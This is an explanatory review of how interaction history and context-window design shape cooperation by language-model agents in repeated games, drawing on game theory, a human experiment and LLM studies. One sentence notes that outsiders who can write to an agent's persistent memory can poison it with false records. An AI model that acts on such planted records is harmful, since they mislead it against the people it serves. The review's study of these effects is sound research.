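# Memory and context windows in language-model agents: how interaction history affects strategic behaviour

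## How language-model agents store and see past rounds

A language model is a program that takes text and produces more text. A language-model agent is a larger program that contains such a model and turns its output into actions, such as a move in a game, an offer in a negotiation or a price in a market. Researchers have these agents play against each other, people or simple scripted opponents to study how they behave when the players' interests partly conflict. Much of this work uses repeated games, in which the same players play many rounds and can react to what the others did before. The other player, negotiator or trader is called the agent's counterpart.

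A language-model agent needs a record of earlier moves to react to them, but the model does not form one by playing, because training fixes its parameters and a round of a game does not change them. The agent therefore knows only what its designers include in its input about earlier rounds. How much they should include is not obvious. A long record might let an agent recognise a reliable counterpart, or it might prolong an old conflict. Anyone who can influence the record also has some influence over the agent's next decision.

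### The past as text in the next prompt

Whenever the surrounding program needs a decision, it sends the model a text, called the prompt, and gets a reply. The model retains nothing from one of these exchanges, or calls, to the next, so Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, write the whole relevant history into the prompt at every step of their simulation. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, start from the same fact and call the written version of past play a "state representation".

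The companies that sell access to models describe them as keeping no memory between requests. OpenAI calls each request "independent and stateless" in its developer documentation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation with each request, and Google's *Manage application history* makes the application responsible for storing the history and selecting what to send. OpenAI and Anthropic will also keep a conversation on their own servers, but this mostly saves the developer work. When a developer chains stored responses together, OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input.

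Every model has a context window that limits how long the prompt can grow. The window is the text the model can read at once when it produces its next output, and developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a size of one million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the others. The reply and any reasoning the model writes before it count against the same limit.

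### Three rounds of a prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns more (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector), but both players earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. A game with this tension is called a social dilemma. Experimenters often use other numbers but keep the four payoffs in the same order. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 300 points to a lone defector and 200 to each of two cooperators, while Hishiki and colleagues give 2 and 1.

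Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate, because a counterpart can answer defection with defection later. That reason lasts only as long as another round may follow, so players' beliefs about when the game will end matter. Liu and colleagues tell their agents that the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the current one, is 99%. With a constant continuation probability *p*, a game lasts 1/(1 − *p*) rounds on average, or 100 in this case, and players never know that they are in the last round.

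Take an agent, Player 1, that meets Player 2 in this game. Before round 1 its program sends a prompt like the following, a shortened adaptation of the template that Liu and colleagues use:

```
You are Player 1. The other player is Player 2. Round 1.
Points: both C, 3 each; both D, 1 each; one D and one C, 5 for D, 0 for C.
Chance of a further round: 99%. Aim for the highest total over all rounds.
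Past rounds: none
Think briefly, then answer C or D.
```

Both players choose C, for cooperate. The program works out the scores and saves them, then builds a new prompt for round 2:

```
You are Player 1. The other player is Player 2. Round 2.
[points, chance of a further round and aim, as before]
Past rounds:
R1: You=C, P2=C -> 3
Think briefly, then answer C or D.
```

Player 1 chooses C again, but Player 2 now chooses D. The prompt for round 3 has one more line:

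```
You are Player 1. The other player is Player 2. Round 3.
[points, chance of a further round and aim, as before]
Past rounds:
R1: You=C, P2=C -> 3
R2: You=C, P2=D -> 0
Think briefly, then answer C or D.
```

Those two lines are all that the agent has of its past. When instructed to think first, the agent writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives its decision; Liu and colleagues allow up to 500 words. If the agent reasoned in round 2 that it would cooperate once more and retaliate if Player 2 took advantage, it can't see that plan in round 3, because the line for round 2 holds only the moves and the score. It has no more access to the reasons behind its own move as Player 1 than Player 2 has.

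### Five designs for an agent's memory

The number of past rounds that an agent gets to read before it decides is its history length. Designers can also change the form of the record, and the same two rounds then look quite different to the agent:

| Design | What the agent reads about the past before round 3 |
|---|---|
| No history | Nothing |
| Last *k* rounds, with *k* = 1 | "R2: You=C, P2=D -> 0" |
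| Full transcript | Both result lines, and the agent's own replies from rounds 1 and 2 |
| Summary | "Player 2 has cooperated once and defected once." |
| Persistent memory | A note from an earlier round, such as "Player 2 may turn on you after a friendly start", if the program loads it |

An agent with no history cannot return a favour or punish a defection, since it knows of neither, but nobody can mislead it about the past. It may still know something about the other agents. The agents of Hishiki and colleagues move around on a plane and play with whoever is near, and even at a history length of zero they can read whether each neighbour is currently cooperating or defecting.

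A window of the last *k* rounds gives the agent at round *t* the results of rounds *t* − *k* to *t* − 1. Older rounds are dropped. The game program writes every line, so a counterpart can affect the record only through its moves. With *k* = 1, Player 1 in the example sees the defection but not the cooperation before it, and a single round of mutual cooperation would remove the defection from the window too. Liu and colleagues set *k* at values from 0 to 80 and Hishiki and colleagues at values from 0 to 3, but *k* does not measure quite the same thing in the two studies. In Liu and colleagues' games, the same two or three players meet every round, and one list covers everything. Hishiki and colleagues keep a separate list for each opponent, even when that opponent moves out of range, so an agent with *k* = 3 may have many records to read if it has many neighbours it has met before.

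A full transcript also contains what the agent wrote. In what Goodyear and colleagues call full-chat prompting, the program adds each round's result to a running dialogue that includes the agent's earlier replies, so old plans remain available. If the players can talk, the dialogue also includes the counterpart's messages. The developer can also invent parts of the agent's past, because Anthropic allows developers to write earlier replies themselves, and the model then reads them as its own.

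A full transcript keeps every round until it fills the context window. A bare list of results fills the window very slowly, since 500 rounds at perhaps twenty tokens a line come to about 10,000 tokens. Including the agent's replies fills it much faster. Liu and colleagues cap each reply at 2,000 tokens, so 500 replies of that length would total a million tokens if their program fed them back to the agent, which it does not. A transcript that looks complete may still lack the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's service removes the separate reasoning blocks from earlier turns on its older models but keeps them by default on the newer ones. Two experimenters who both report using full transcripts may therefore have given their agents different records of past rounds.

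Once the window is full, Anthropic's service rejects the prompt, and some chat programs drop the oldest messages to make room. Compaction instead replaces a long history with a shorter summary. In the service that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, the model writes the summary, either when the developer's program asks for one or when the prompt passes a set length. Developers can keep the latest turns word for word and can substitute their own instructions for writing the summary. The model, the developer's instructions and the counterpart's messages can therefore all affect what the summary says. Its wording determines which details are lost. For example, "cooperated once and defected once" leaves out the order, so the same sentence would describe both Player 2 and a counterpart that defected first and then cooperated.

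The word "summary" is easy to misread in this literature. The prompts that Goodyear and colleagues call summarised still list every round with its choices and payoffs but leave out the agent's earlier replies, so they are closer to a context window long enough to hold the whole game than to compaction.

Persistent memory is stored outside the model, in a file or a database, and remains after a session ends. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts storing, updating and discarding information in memory banks, scratchpads and to-do lists in one category of agent action, and retrieving relevant information in another. Some agents, such as the pricing agents with notes files, write down plans or lessons in one round and read them in the next. When the stored memory is too large to show in full, the program searches it and puts only the matches into the prompt. An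 earlier defection can therefore be missing from the prompt because the agent never wrote it down or because the search did not find it. Notes also mix observation with judgement. An agent that writes "Player 2 is untrustworthy" after round 2 may still be reading that judgement at round 50 without seeing the one round it was based on.

An agent and its designer can write to the agent's persistent memory. If the memory also takes in messages, documents or entries from other agents, outsiders can write to it too, and can poison it with false records.

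### How much, what and whose

Designers can vary the amount of history an agent reads, its content, and whose history it is. Changing the amount nearly always changes the content too. Suppose Player 2 defects in round 2 and both players cooperate in every later round. An agent that sees only the last round (*k* = 1) has no defection in its prompt from round 4 on, while one that sees the last 80 rounds (*k* = 80) has it there through round 82. If the agent with the longer window cooperates less, the cause could be the length of its prompt or the recorded defection. To find out which, an experimenter must hold the number of rounds fixed and change their content.

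The history an agent sees can also include a measure of how well it did. In a repeated traffic game, Goodyear and colleagues show some agents their past payoffs and others their regret, which is the gap between the payoff a player got and the payoff its best choice would have brought, given what everyone else did. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators each get a payoff of 3 but have a regret of 2, because either could have got 5 by defecting. Both figures are accurate, but they give very different impressions, since the payoff makes the round look like a success and the regret makes it look like a missed opportunity.

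The record of past rounds may cover the agent's own moves, the counterpart's moves towards it, or the counterpart's dealings with third parties, which amount to a reputation. Goodyear and colleagues compare agents that read only their own past choices with agents that read everyone's. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, an agent without its counterpart's moves in its prompt can still infer them from its own moves and scores. For example, if it cooperated and scored 0, its counterpart defected. An agent that reads everyone's moves does not have to make this inference.

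### Three other games, and what counts as cooperation

In a public goods game, each player chooses whether to cooperate by contributing to a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. Liu and colleagues give three players 1 point each and multiply the pool by 1.5. A player gets back only 0.5 from their own contributed point, but each player ends up with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and only 1 if nobody does.

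In the classic trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Sending and returning are the cooperative actions. Liu and colleagues reduce this to a single choice for each player between cooperating and defecting, with 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. Defecting against a cooperator raises a player's payoff from 10 to 20 in one role but lowers it from 10 to 6 in the other, so only one player has an incentive to do it.

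In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim a whole number, here from 2 to 5. If the claims match, both players earn that amount. If they differ, the player with the lower claim earns that claim plus 2, and the other earns the lower claim minus 2. A claim of 4 against 5 earns 6, so each player has a reason to undercut the other, all the way down to 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

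The usual measure in all these games is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which agents choose the cooperative action. This measure can be crude, since two travellers who settle on a claim of 4 have a cooperation rate of zero but earn 4 of a possible 5 points a round.

### When cooperation is the wrong aim

A high cooperation rate benefits the players but may harm other people. Two competing sellers, for example, are in a social dilemma because each could gain by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. They cooperate by keeping prices high, so a memory design that helped them cooperate would make buyers pay more.

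Cooperation can also be a mistake by the agent's own standard. Against a counterpart that always defects, each cooperative move earns 0 points where defection would earn 1, so an agent that never stops cooperating forgoes 100 points over an average game of 100 rounds. A few cooperative moves may still be worth making to test whether the counterpart will respond, but the agent needs some record of the test to know that it failed.

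## What game theory and human experiments predict about longer memory

Game theorists have worked out in some detail what players can achieve in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with different amounts of memory. Their results apply to any player that follows a rule, whether a person, a short program or a language-model agent. Self-interested players need some memory to cooperate, but the case that they need a lot is weaker.

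### Why cooperation needs some memory

Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* that players who remember no past rounds can use only unconditional strategies, such as always defecting or cooperating with a fixed probability. When neither player has any memory, no later loss offsets the immediate gain from defecting, so each does best to defect in every round, however likely another round is.

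A player with some memory can make its own cooperation depend on the counterpart's. The harshest way to do this is a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the counterpart defects, then defect in every later round. To see when it works, write *T* for the payoff of a lone defector (5 in the standard game), *R* for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1) and *p* for the continuation probability. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates expects a total of *R*/(1 − *p*). A player who defects now gets *T* once and at most *P* in each later round, which comes to *T* + *pP*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good if

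*R*/(1 − *p*) ≥ *T* + *pP*/(1 − *p*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* and rearranging gives

*p* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%. At a continuation probability of 99%, permanent cooperation earns 300 points on average, while defecting at once earns 5 + 99 = 104. The threat is also believable, because a player who expects the other to defect for good can't gain by cooperating alone.

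Grim trigger needs only one round of memory if the player can see its own last move as well as the counterpart's. The rule "cooperate if we both cooperated last round, otherwise defect" has the same effect, because after any defection the player defects in every later round. *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (2021) lists grim trigger among the strategies with one round of memory that can support cooperation. In theory, therefore, an agent with a history length of 1 has enough history for mutual cooperation.

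### The folk theorem and its limits

Threats of punishment can sustain many other outcomes too. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than mutual defection can arise in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. For example, two players who take turns defecting average 2.5 points each, and the threat of permanent defection can keep them taking turns. Constant defection also remains an equilibrium at every continuation probability, because the best reply to a counterpart that always defects is to always defect.

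The folk theorem thus establishes that cooperation is possible, but not that players will achieve it. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, argue that it is more useful to ask how often each kind of strategy arises and how long it lasts. Liu and colleagues contrast the theorem with the "memory curse", their name for a fall in cooperation as history length grows, but the two are compatible because agents that end up in permanent defection have moved to another equilibrium of the same game.

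The effect of a longer memory depends on how players use it. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, considers agents that use the history to predict the counterpart's next move and then choose the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to either move is to defect, so a longer record may improve the prediction but does not change the choice. To find a reason to cooperate, an agent has to estimate the counterpart's whole strategy and compare the long-run results of different plans. Kang proves that agents who do this eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, provided, among other conditions, that their initial beliefs give some weight to the strategies the other players actually use. The proof does not guarantee that the equilibrium is cooperative. Kang also reports that the theory fits simulations in which one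 model, Qwen 3.5-27B, played five games against copies of itself.

### Memory-*k* strategies and Press and Dyson's result

A memory-*k* strategy gives a probability of cooperating for every possible record of the last *k* rounds. One round between two players has four possible outcomes, so a memory-1 strategy consists of four probabilities and a memory-2 strategy of 16. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) gives some familiar examples. "Always defect" needs no memory. Tit-for-tat, which copies the counterpart's last move, needs one round, and tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the counterpart has defected twice in a row, needs two. For *k* = 80 there are about 10<sup>48</sup> possible records, so no player can have a separate response to each. Any usable rule for a long window has to treat many records alike, for example by counting the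 defections in them.

An agent that sees 80 rounds can still play tit-for-tat. Extra history therefore removes no options against a counterpart with a fixed strategy, and an agent that does worse with it must be using it badly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that remembering more than such a counterpart gives an agent no advantage, however well it uses the extra history.

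Suppose player X remembers one round and player Y remembers 80. After a round of mutual cooperation, Y always cooperates if the round before it was also mutually cooperative, and otherwise cooperates half the time. If the earlier round was mutually cooperative in 90% of these cases, Y cooperates in 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of them. X can't respond differently to the two situations because it remembers only the last round. Now replace Y with a player who also remembers one round and cooperates after each possible outcome as often as Y did on average, which is 95% of the time after mutual cooperation. Both players' long-run scores stay exactly the same.

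In general, let *H*<sub>0</sub> be the recent rounds that both players remember and *H*<sub>1</sub> the older rounds that only Y remembers. The short-memory strategy equivalent to Y's is

*P*(*y* | *H*<sub>0</sub>) = Σ *P*(*y* | *H*<sub>0</sub>, *H*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*H*<sub>1</sub> | *H*<sub>0</sub>),

where *y* is Y's move and the sum runs over all possible older histories. The step works because X's move, given the recent rounds, does not depend on the older ones. Scores depend only on how often each pair of moves occurs, and averaging Y's responses leaves those frequencies unchanged. Press and Dyson needed the result to show that memory-1 strategies, including extortionate ones that make yielding the counterpart's best reply while the extorter keeps the larger share of the gains, also work against players with longer memories.

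The proof assumes that a game with the same available moves and payoffs repeats indefinitely, that players care about their average score, and that X ignores the older rounds. A counterpart that slowly becomes warier over hundreds of rounds is using a long memory, so the result does not cover it when Y's own memory is shorter. Y's equivalent strategy depends on how often each older history occurs, and Press and Dyson note that in practice Y would have to play or simulate the game for long enough to find out. An agent facing an unknown counterpart may therefore need a long record to learn how that counterpart plays, even if a one-round rule would be enough afterwards.

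### The case for longer memory

Longer memory could make cooperation easier to reach even if it brings no direct advantage in payoff. Stewart and Plotkin study this in simulated populations where players copy strategies that earn more. They call a cooperative strategy robust if no uncooperative strategy can spread in a population that uses it, and a defecting strategy robust if no other kind can displace it. They estimate how likely a randomly chosen strategy of each type is to be robust, and they find that robust cooperative strategies become more common relative to robust defecting ones as memory grows.

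Stewart and Plotkin's explanation is that players with longer memories are better at punishing rare defections. An occasional defector in a cooperative population has a lot to lose from this punishment, but a rare cooperator among defectors loses little, because the others would defect anyway. Stewart and Plotkin also let memory length evolve in a population of ten, starting from one round. When the players met in pairs, memories lengthened and cooperators replaced defectors. When all ten played a public goods game together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection stayed dominant.

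These results are consistent with Press and Dyson's. A memory-1 strategy that resists every memory-1 invader also resists invaders with longer memories. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, longer memory helps by increasing the number of cooperative strategies that can resist invasion. That matters most when strategies arise at random, as they do in their model. A language model's tendencies come from its training, so we can't infer from the larger number of good cooperative strategies whether it will follow one of them.

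The form of the memory matters too. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, found that cooperation evolved more readily with two rounds of memory than with one, but that longer memory didn't help in this way if players remembered only how many times the others had cooperated, and not in which rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with memories of one to three rounds, although longer memory still helped a little when players kept only the count. A language-model agent may be left with only the count when its history is compacted.

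Glynatsi and colleagues also worked out how forgiving a player with a long memory can be. They used the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up *c* and the counterpart gains a larger benefit *b*. A player who counts the defections among the counterpart's last *n* moves can sustain full cooperation if each remembered defection lowers its probability of cooperating by at least *c*/(*nb*). A defection stays in the window for *n* rounds, so at this minimum the defector loses *n* × *c*/(*nb*) × *b* = *c* in expected benefits, the same amount it saved by not cooperating.

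If *b* is twice *c*, a player with a two-round window should cooperate with at most 75% probability after one remembered defection. With an 80-round window, the limit is 99.4%. The total punishment is the same, but the player spreads it over 80 rounds instead of two. A player with an 80-round window who cut its cooperation by 25 percentage points for each remembered defection would punish forty times as much as needed.

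Individual players may have no reason to adopt longer memory, even when it helps the group. Schmid and colleagues paired players who had different sets of available strategies, and found that those with the more complex set often lost out to those with the simpler one. Yet the group did best when everyone used the more complex set, so choosing how much to remember was itself a social dilemma.

### The case for shorter memory

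The opposing argument is that players who remember more find it harder to forgive. Hishiki and colleagues review earlier models, including some in which long memories trap players in cycles of punishment and others in which cooperation peaks at an intermediate memory length. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cite Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel's *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (2012) as one of the simulation studies that favour an intermediate length. They add that in those simulations each player interacts with several neighbours at once, so the findings may not apply to two-player games.

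A longer record is more likely to contain an accidental defection, so forgiveness can depend on the record's length. Suppose two players both mean to cooperate, but each defects by accident in 1% of rounds, independently of the other. The probability that a round has no accident is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The probability of no accidents is 0.9801<sup>2</sup> = 0.961 over 2 rounds and 0.9801<sup>80</sup> = 0.200 over 80 rounds. A 2-round window therefore contains at least one accident about 4% of the time, and an 80-round window about 80% of the time, even though the players are equally reliable in both cases.

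Whether the blemish does any harm depends on the agent's decision rule. The table shows how often an agent would choose to defect against a counterpart that defects only by accident, in 1% of rounds:

| The agent's decision rule | 2-round window | 80-round window |
|---|---|---|
| Defect if the counterpart's last move was a defection | 1% | 1% |
| Defect if any defection by the counterpart is in view | 2% | 55% |
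| Defect unless the counterpart cooperated in more than half of the rounds in view | 2% | almost 0% |
| Defect with a probability equal to half the share of defections in view | 0.5% | 0.5% |

An agent that defects whenever it can see a past defection does badly with a long window, because it would spend more than half of the game punishing a counterpart that defected only by accident. An agent that looks only at the last move behaves the same in both cases. One that follows the majority of moves does better with the longer window, because one accident among 80 moves barely changes the proportion of defections. Glynatsi and colleagues' limit gives the last rule in the table when *b* is twice *c*.

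The figures assume that the counterpart does not retaliate. If both players defect whenever a defection by the other is in view, each retaliation enters the other player's record, and with any window of two rounds or more, both defect permanently from the second round after the accident. Two tit-for-tat players do a little better at first. After an accident they take turns defecting, which gives each an average of 2.5 points instead of 3, until a second accident leaves both defecting permanently.

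Forgiveness can break such a chain. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) describes generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, as more stable than the strict version when players make errors. But tolerance can also let a defector exploit an agent for longer. If a counterpart cooperates for 80 rounds and then defects every time, an agent that follows the majority of an 80-round window will keep cooperating for another 40 rounds and score nothing in any of them. With a 2-round window, it would stop after one such round.

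### An experiment with people

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of memory length on 368 students at Beijing Normal University. Because it is hard to vary how much a person remembers, they varied what each student could know about the current partner. The students played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and changed partners at random after each round. The screen showed the last *L* rounds that the student and the current partner had played with each other, with *L* set at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 for the whole group. Partners were anonymous, so students couldn't add to this history from their own memory.

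About half of the choices were cooperative at the start. In the groups without any history, the cooperation rate fell to about 10%, as expected if cooperation needs some memory. In all the other groups, it eventually rose above 50%. Over the last 70 of the 140 rounds that Ma and colleagues analysed, it was highest with two rounds of history, at about 60%, which was significantly higher than with no history or with four rounds. This is stronger evidence that cooperation declines somewhere between two and four rounds of history than that it peaks at exactly two.

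Between 70% and 80% of the students behaved as conditional cooperators, meaning they chose whatever their partner had chosen in most of the rounds shown on the screen. The effect of seeing more rounds depended on what had happened in them. After unbroken mutual cooperation, students who saw more rounds were less likely to defect. But when the record contained only defections, students who saw two to four rounds were significantly less likely to return to cooperation than those who saw only one.

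Ma and colleagues combine the two effects in a formula. If the partner cooperated in *n* of the *L* rounds shown, a conditional cooperator cooperates with probability

(*n*/*L*)<sup>*αL*</sup> × (1 − *σ*<sup>*L*</sup>),

with *α* at about 0.097 and *σ* at about 0.300. For a spotless record this gives 91% with two rounds and 99% with four. For a record that is half defections, it gives 80% with two rounds and 76% with four. The formula, placed in a model of how strategies spread, reproduces the peak at two rounds. However, Ma and colleagues chose *α* and *σ* to fit the very cooperation rates that the model is meant to explain, so the close match is weak evidence for it.

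The experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that more history can reduce cooperation among people, but not how people would use a much longer record. Liu and colleagues therefore go further than the data when they cite it as evidence that an excessively long memory overwhelms people with historical noise. Ma and colleagues showed each student at most four rounds, whereas Liu and colleagues gave their agents up to 80. Each student had seven possible partners, so four remembered rounds with one of them typically reached back about 28 rounds of play, which is still short compared with what a context window can hold.

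### When forgetting is an advantage

In all of these models and in the experiment, a shorter memory affects cooperation through how players use their records. Forgetting can also help a player by changing what others expect of it. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, model a player who can choose to forget particular information while the other players watch. They cite Conitzer (2019) as earlier work on whether players could design how they forget and commit to it.

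One of their examples is a sale of information. A buyer will not pay without inspecting the information, but once it has done so, it no longer needs to pay. If the seller foresees this, no sale takes place, even when both would have gained from one. If the buyer can commit to forgetting what it saw unless it pays, the seller can safely show the information and the trade can go ahead. Similarly, an auctioneer that is sure to forget the losing bids can't use them against the bidders later. A negotiator that forgets past offers can't build a reputation for holding out, which may bring a deal sooner.

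The same ability would be a handicap in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If an agent could prove that it forgets every round, its counterpart could defect without fear of retaliation. Forgetting helps an agent when others hold back because they fear what it will do with its knowledge, but harms it when its memory is what deters others from defecting.

It is easy to make a language-model agent forget something but much harder to prove to a counterpart that it has. Schlegel and Sun note that people cannot prove they have forgotten something and that a software agent could keep a hidden copy. They propose using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields data even from the machine's owner. The hardware can give outsiders cryptographic proof of which program is running there, and that program can delete the information after use. Researchers have broken into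 such environments by measuring the timing of memory operations and other side effects of computation, so the proof is only as reliable as the hardware. The environment also does not protect information that leaves it, so deleting the agent's record does not help if its operator has already seen the information in the agent's output.

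## Experiments that vary how many past rounds agents can see

The students in Ma and colleagues' experiment saw at most four past rounds with a partner, but a language-model agent can read hundreds. The first experiments with language models in repeated games made little use of this capacity. They were short, and most showed the agent the full history.

### Early experiments with GPT-4 and Llama 2

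*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten-round games with the full history in the prompt. In one prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 played against a scripted player that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. The result was the same when the experimenters reordered or renamed the options, or replaced points with dollars or coins.

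This was good play, even if it looks like a grudge. The agents knew how many rounds there would be. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Defecting also earns more against a player that will cooperate whatever happens. With the standard payoffs, it earns 45 points over nine rounds, compared with 27 for cooperating. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the scripted player would do, it defected in all ten rounds.

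When told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3. The recorded defection was the same, but one sentence elsewhere in the prompt changed GPT-4's response to it. Because the full history was always in view, the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have started cooperating again once the defection had dropped out of a shorter window.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) varied how many past rounds the agent could see. They ran 100-round games against a scripted opponent that always defects, and repeated each game 100 times. They chose this opponent because the agent should clearly defect too once the pattern is evident. Llama 2, a model from Meta, moved to steady defection within five to ten rounds. With a ten-round window, it continued to defect until the end. With the full history, its cooperation soon began to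 rise again, and after round 50 it cooperated almost every time.

Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 generally leans towards cooperation and is poor at drawing conclusions from long prompts. In separate games, they tested whether the models could find individual facts in the record, such as what a player had done in round 5, and the models answered most types of question correctly at least 80% of the time. Llama 2 did badly only on running totals, until the experimenters wrote the totals into the prompt. An agent can therefore look up any past round and still not act on what the rounds have in common.

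Only Llama 2 drifted back to cooperation when it could see more past rounds, which made it easier to exploit. The cooperation rates of Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 did not change with the size of the window.

### The memory curse study

Liu and colleagues found mostly the opposite effect when they gave agents longer histories. They tested seven open-weight models: two from OpenAI (GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B), two from Meta (Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B), and one each from Google (Gemma-3-12B), Mistral (Mistral-7B) and Alibaba (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B). Two or three copies of the same model played each other in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the simplified trust game, and the agents saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers ran each combination of model, game and history length three times, for 756 runs in total. The models generated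 text with some randomness, so an agent that nearly always cooperated could still occasionally defect unprovoked.

Liu and colleagues sort the 28 pairs of model and game into two groups. Cooperation declined as the window grew in 18 pairs, which they call "memory cursed". They report at least 95% cooperation at every history length in the other ten, which they call "memory immune". The table gives the cooperation rates, in per cent, for seven of the pairs, the last three of which are immune.

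| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 20.4 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
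| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 |

The 95% figure can only apply to agents that see some history, because nine of the ten immune pairs fall below it when they see no past rounds. Even with windows of two rounds or more, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is an exception, falling to 90.2% in the trust game when it sees ten rounds.

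Cooperation is usually low when agents see no history, high when they see a little, and then declines as they see more. Showing agents one past round raised cooperation in 24 of the 28 pairs, as theory predicts. Liu and colleagues say that cooperation most often peaks at two rounds, but in their own results it peaks at one round in nine of the 18 cursed pairs and at two rounds in only four. The graphs in the main text start at two rounds, so they don't show the peaks at one round.

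All 18 cursed model-game pairs cooperated less with 80 rounds in view than with two. In the trust game, cooperation fell by only 3 percentage points for Mistral-7B but by 85 for GPT-OSS-120B. Half of the pairs fell by more than 39 points. Neither the model nor the game alone predicts the outcome. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but its cooperation collapsed in the other three games. Llama-3.3-70B was immune in three games, but in the trust game its cooperation rate fell from 100% with one round of history to 6.9% with 80. Five of the seven models were immune in the prisoner's dilemma, the most of any game, and only one was immune in the trust game, the fewest.

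### Where the decline begins

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 84.9% with three rounds of history to 36.2% with five. Five rounds take up only about 100 tokens, at around twenty tokens a line, so the difficulty of reading long prompts can't explain the drop. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell only with longer histories, from 98.7% with five rounds to 57.6% with ten and 14.8% with 20.

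A better explanation is that recorded defections make agents defect, and these new defections then enter the record. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning in the public goods game shows how this can keep cooperation from recovering. With two rounds of history, one agent reasoned early on that contributing would encourage the others. With 20 rounds of history, an agent in round 48 planned to withhold its point until both of the others contributed in the same round. If all three agents follow that rule, none will contribute first and cooperation can't resume. Liu and colleagues picked these two examples to illustrate the pattern, and the reasons a model writes down don't always determine its choice. But the explanation also fits a test in which much of the cooperation returned after they replaced most of the real record with invented cooperative rounds.

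If small accidents early in a game can determine how the rest of it goes, runs of the same game should end very differently, and many did. In the traveller's dilemma with 40 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46.6 percentage points across three runs. One run with almost full cooperation and two with almost none would produce these figures. In that case, the average would not be close to the result of any single run, and a fourth run could have changed it substantially.

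The cooperation rate also exaggerates some of the losses. As Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's window grew from two rounds to 80 in the traveller's dilemma, its cooperation rate fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points a round. The agents had probably settled on claims of 4, which don't count as cooperation. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell by a similar amount, from 92.8% to 12.6%, but its payoff fell from 4.77 to 2.43, close to the 2 points that players get once they have undercut each other down to the lowest claim.

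### How long the games really were

Liu and colleagues describe the length of their games inconsistently. They describe a method in which each game had a 0.99 probability of continuing after every round, up to a maximum of 500 rounds, but elsewhere they refer to interactions of 500 rounds.

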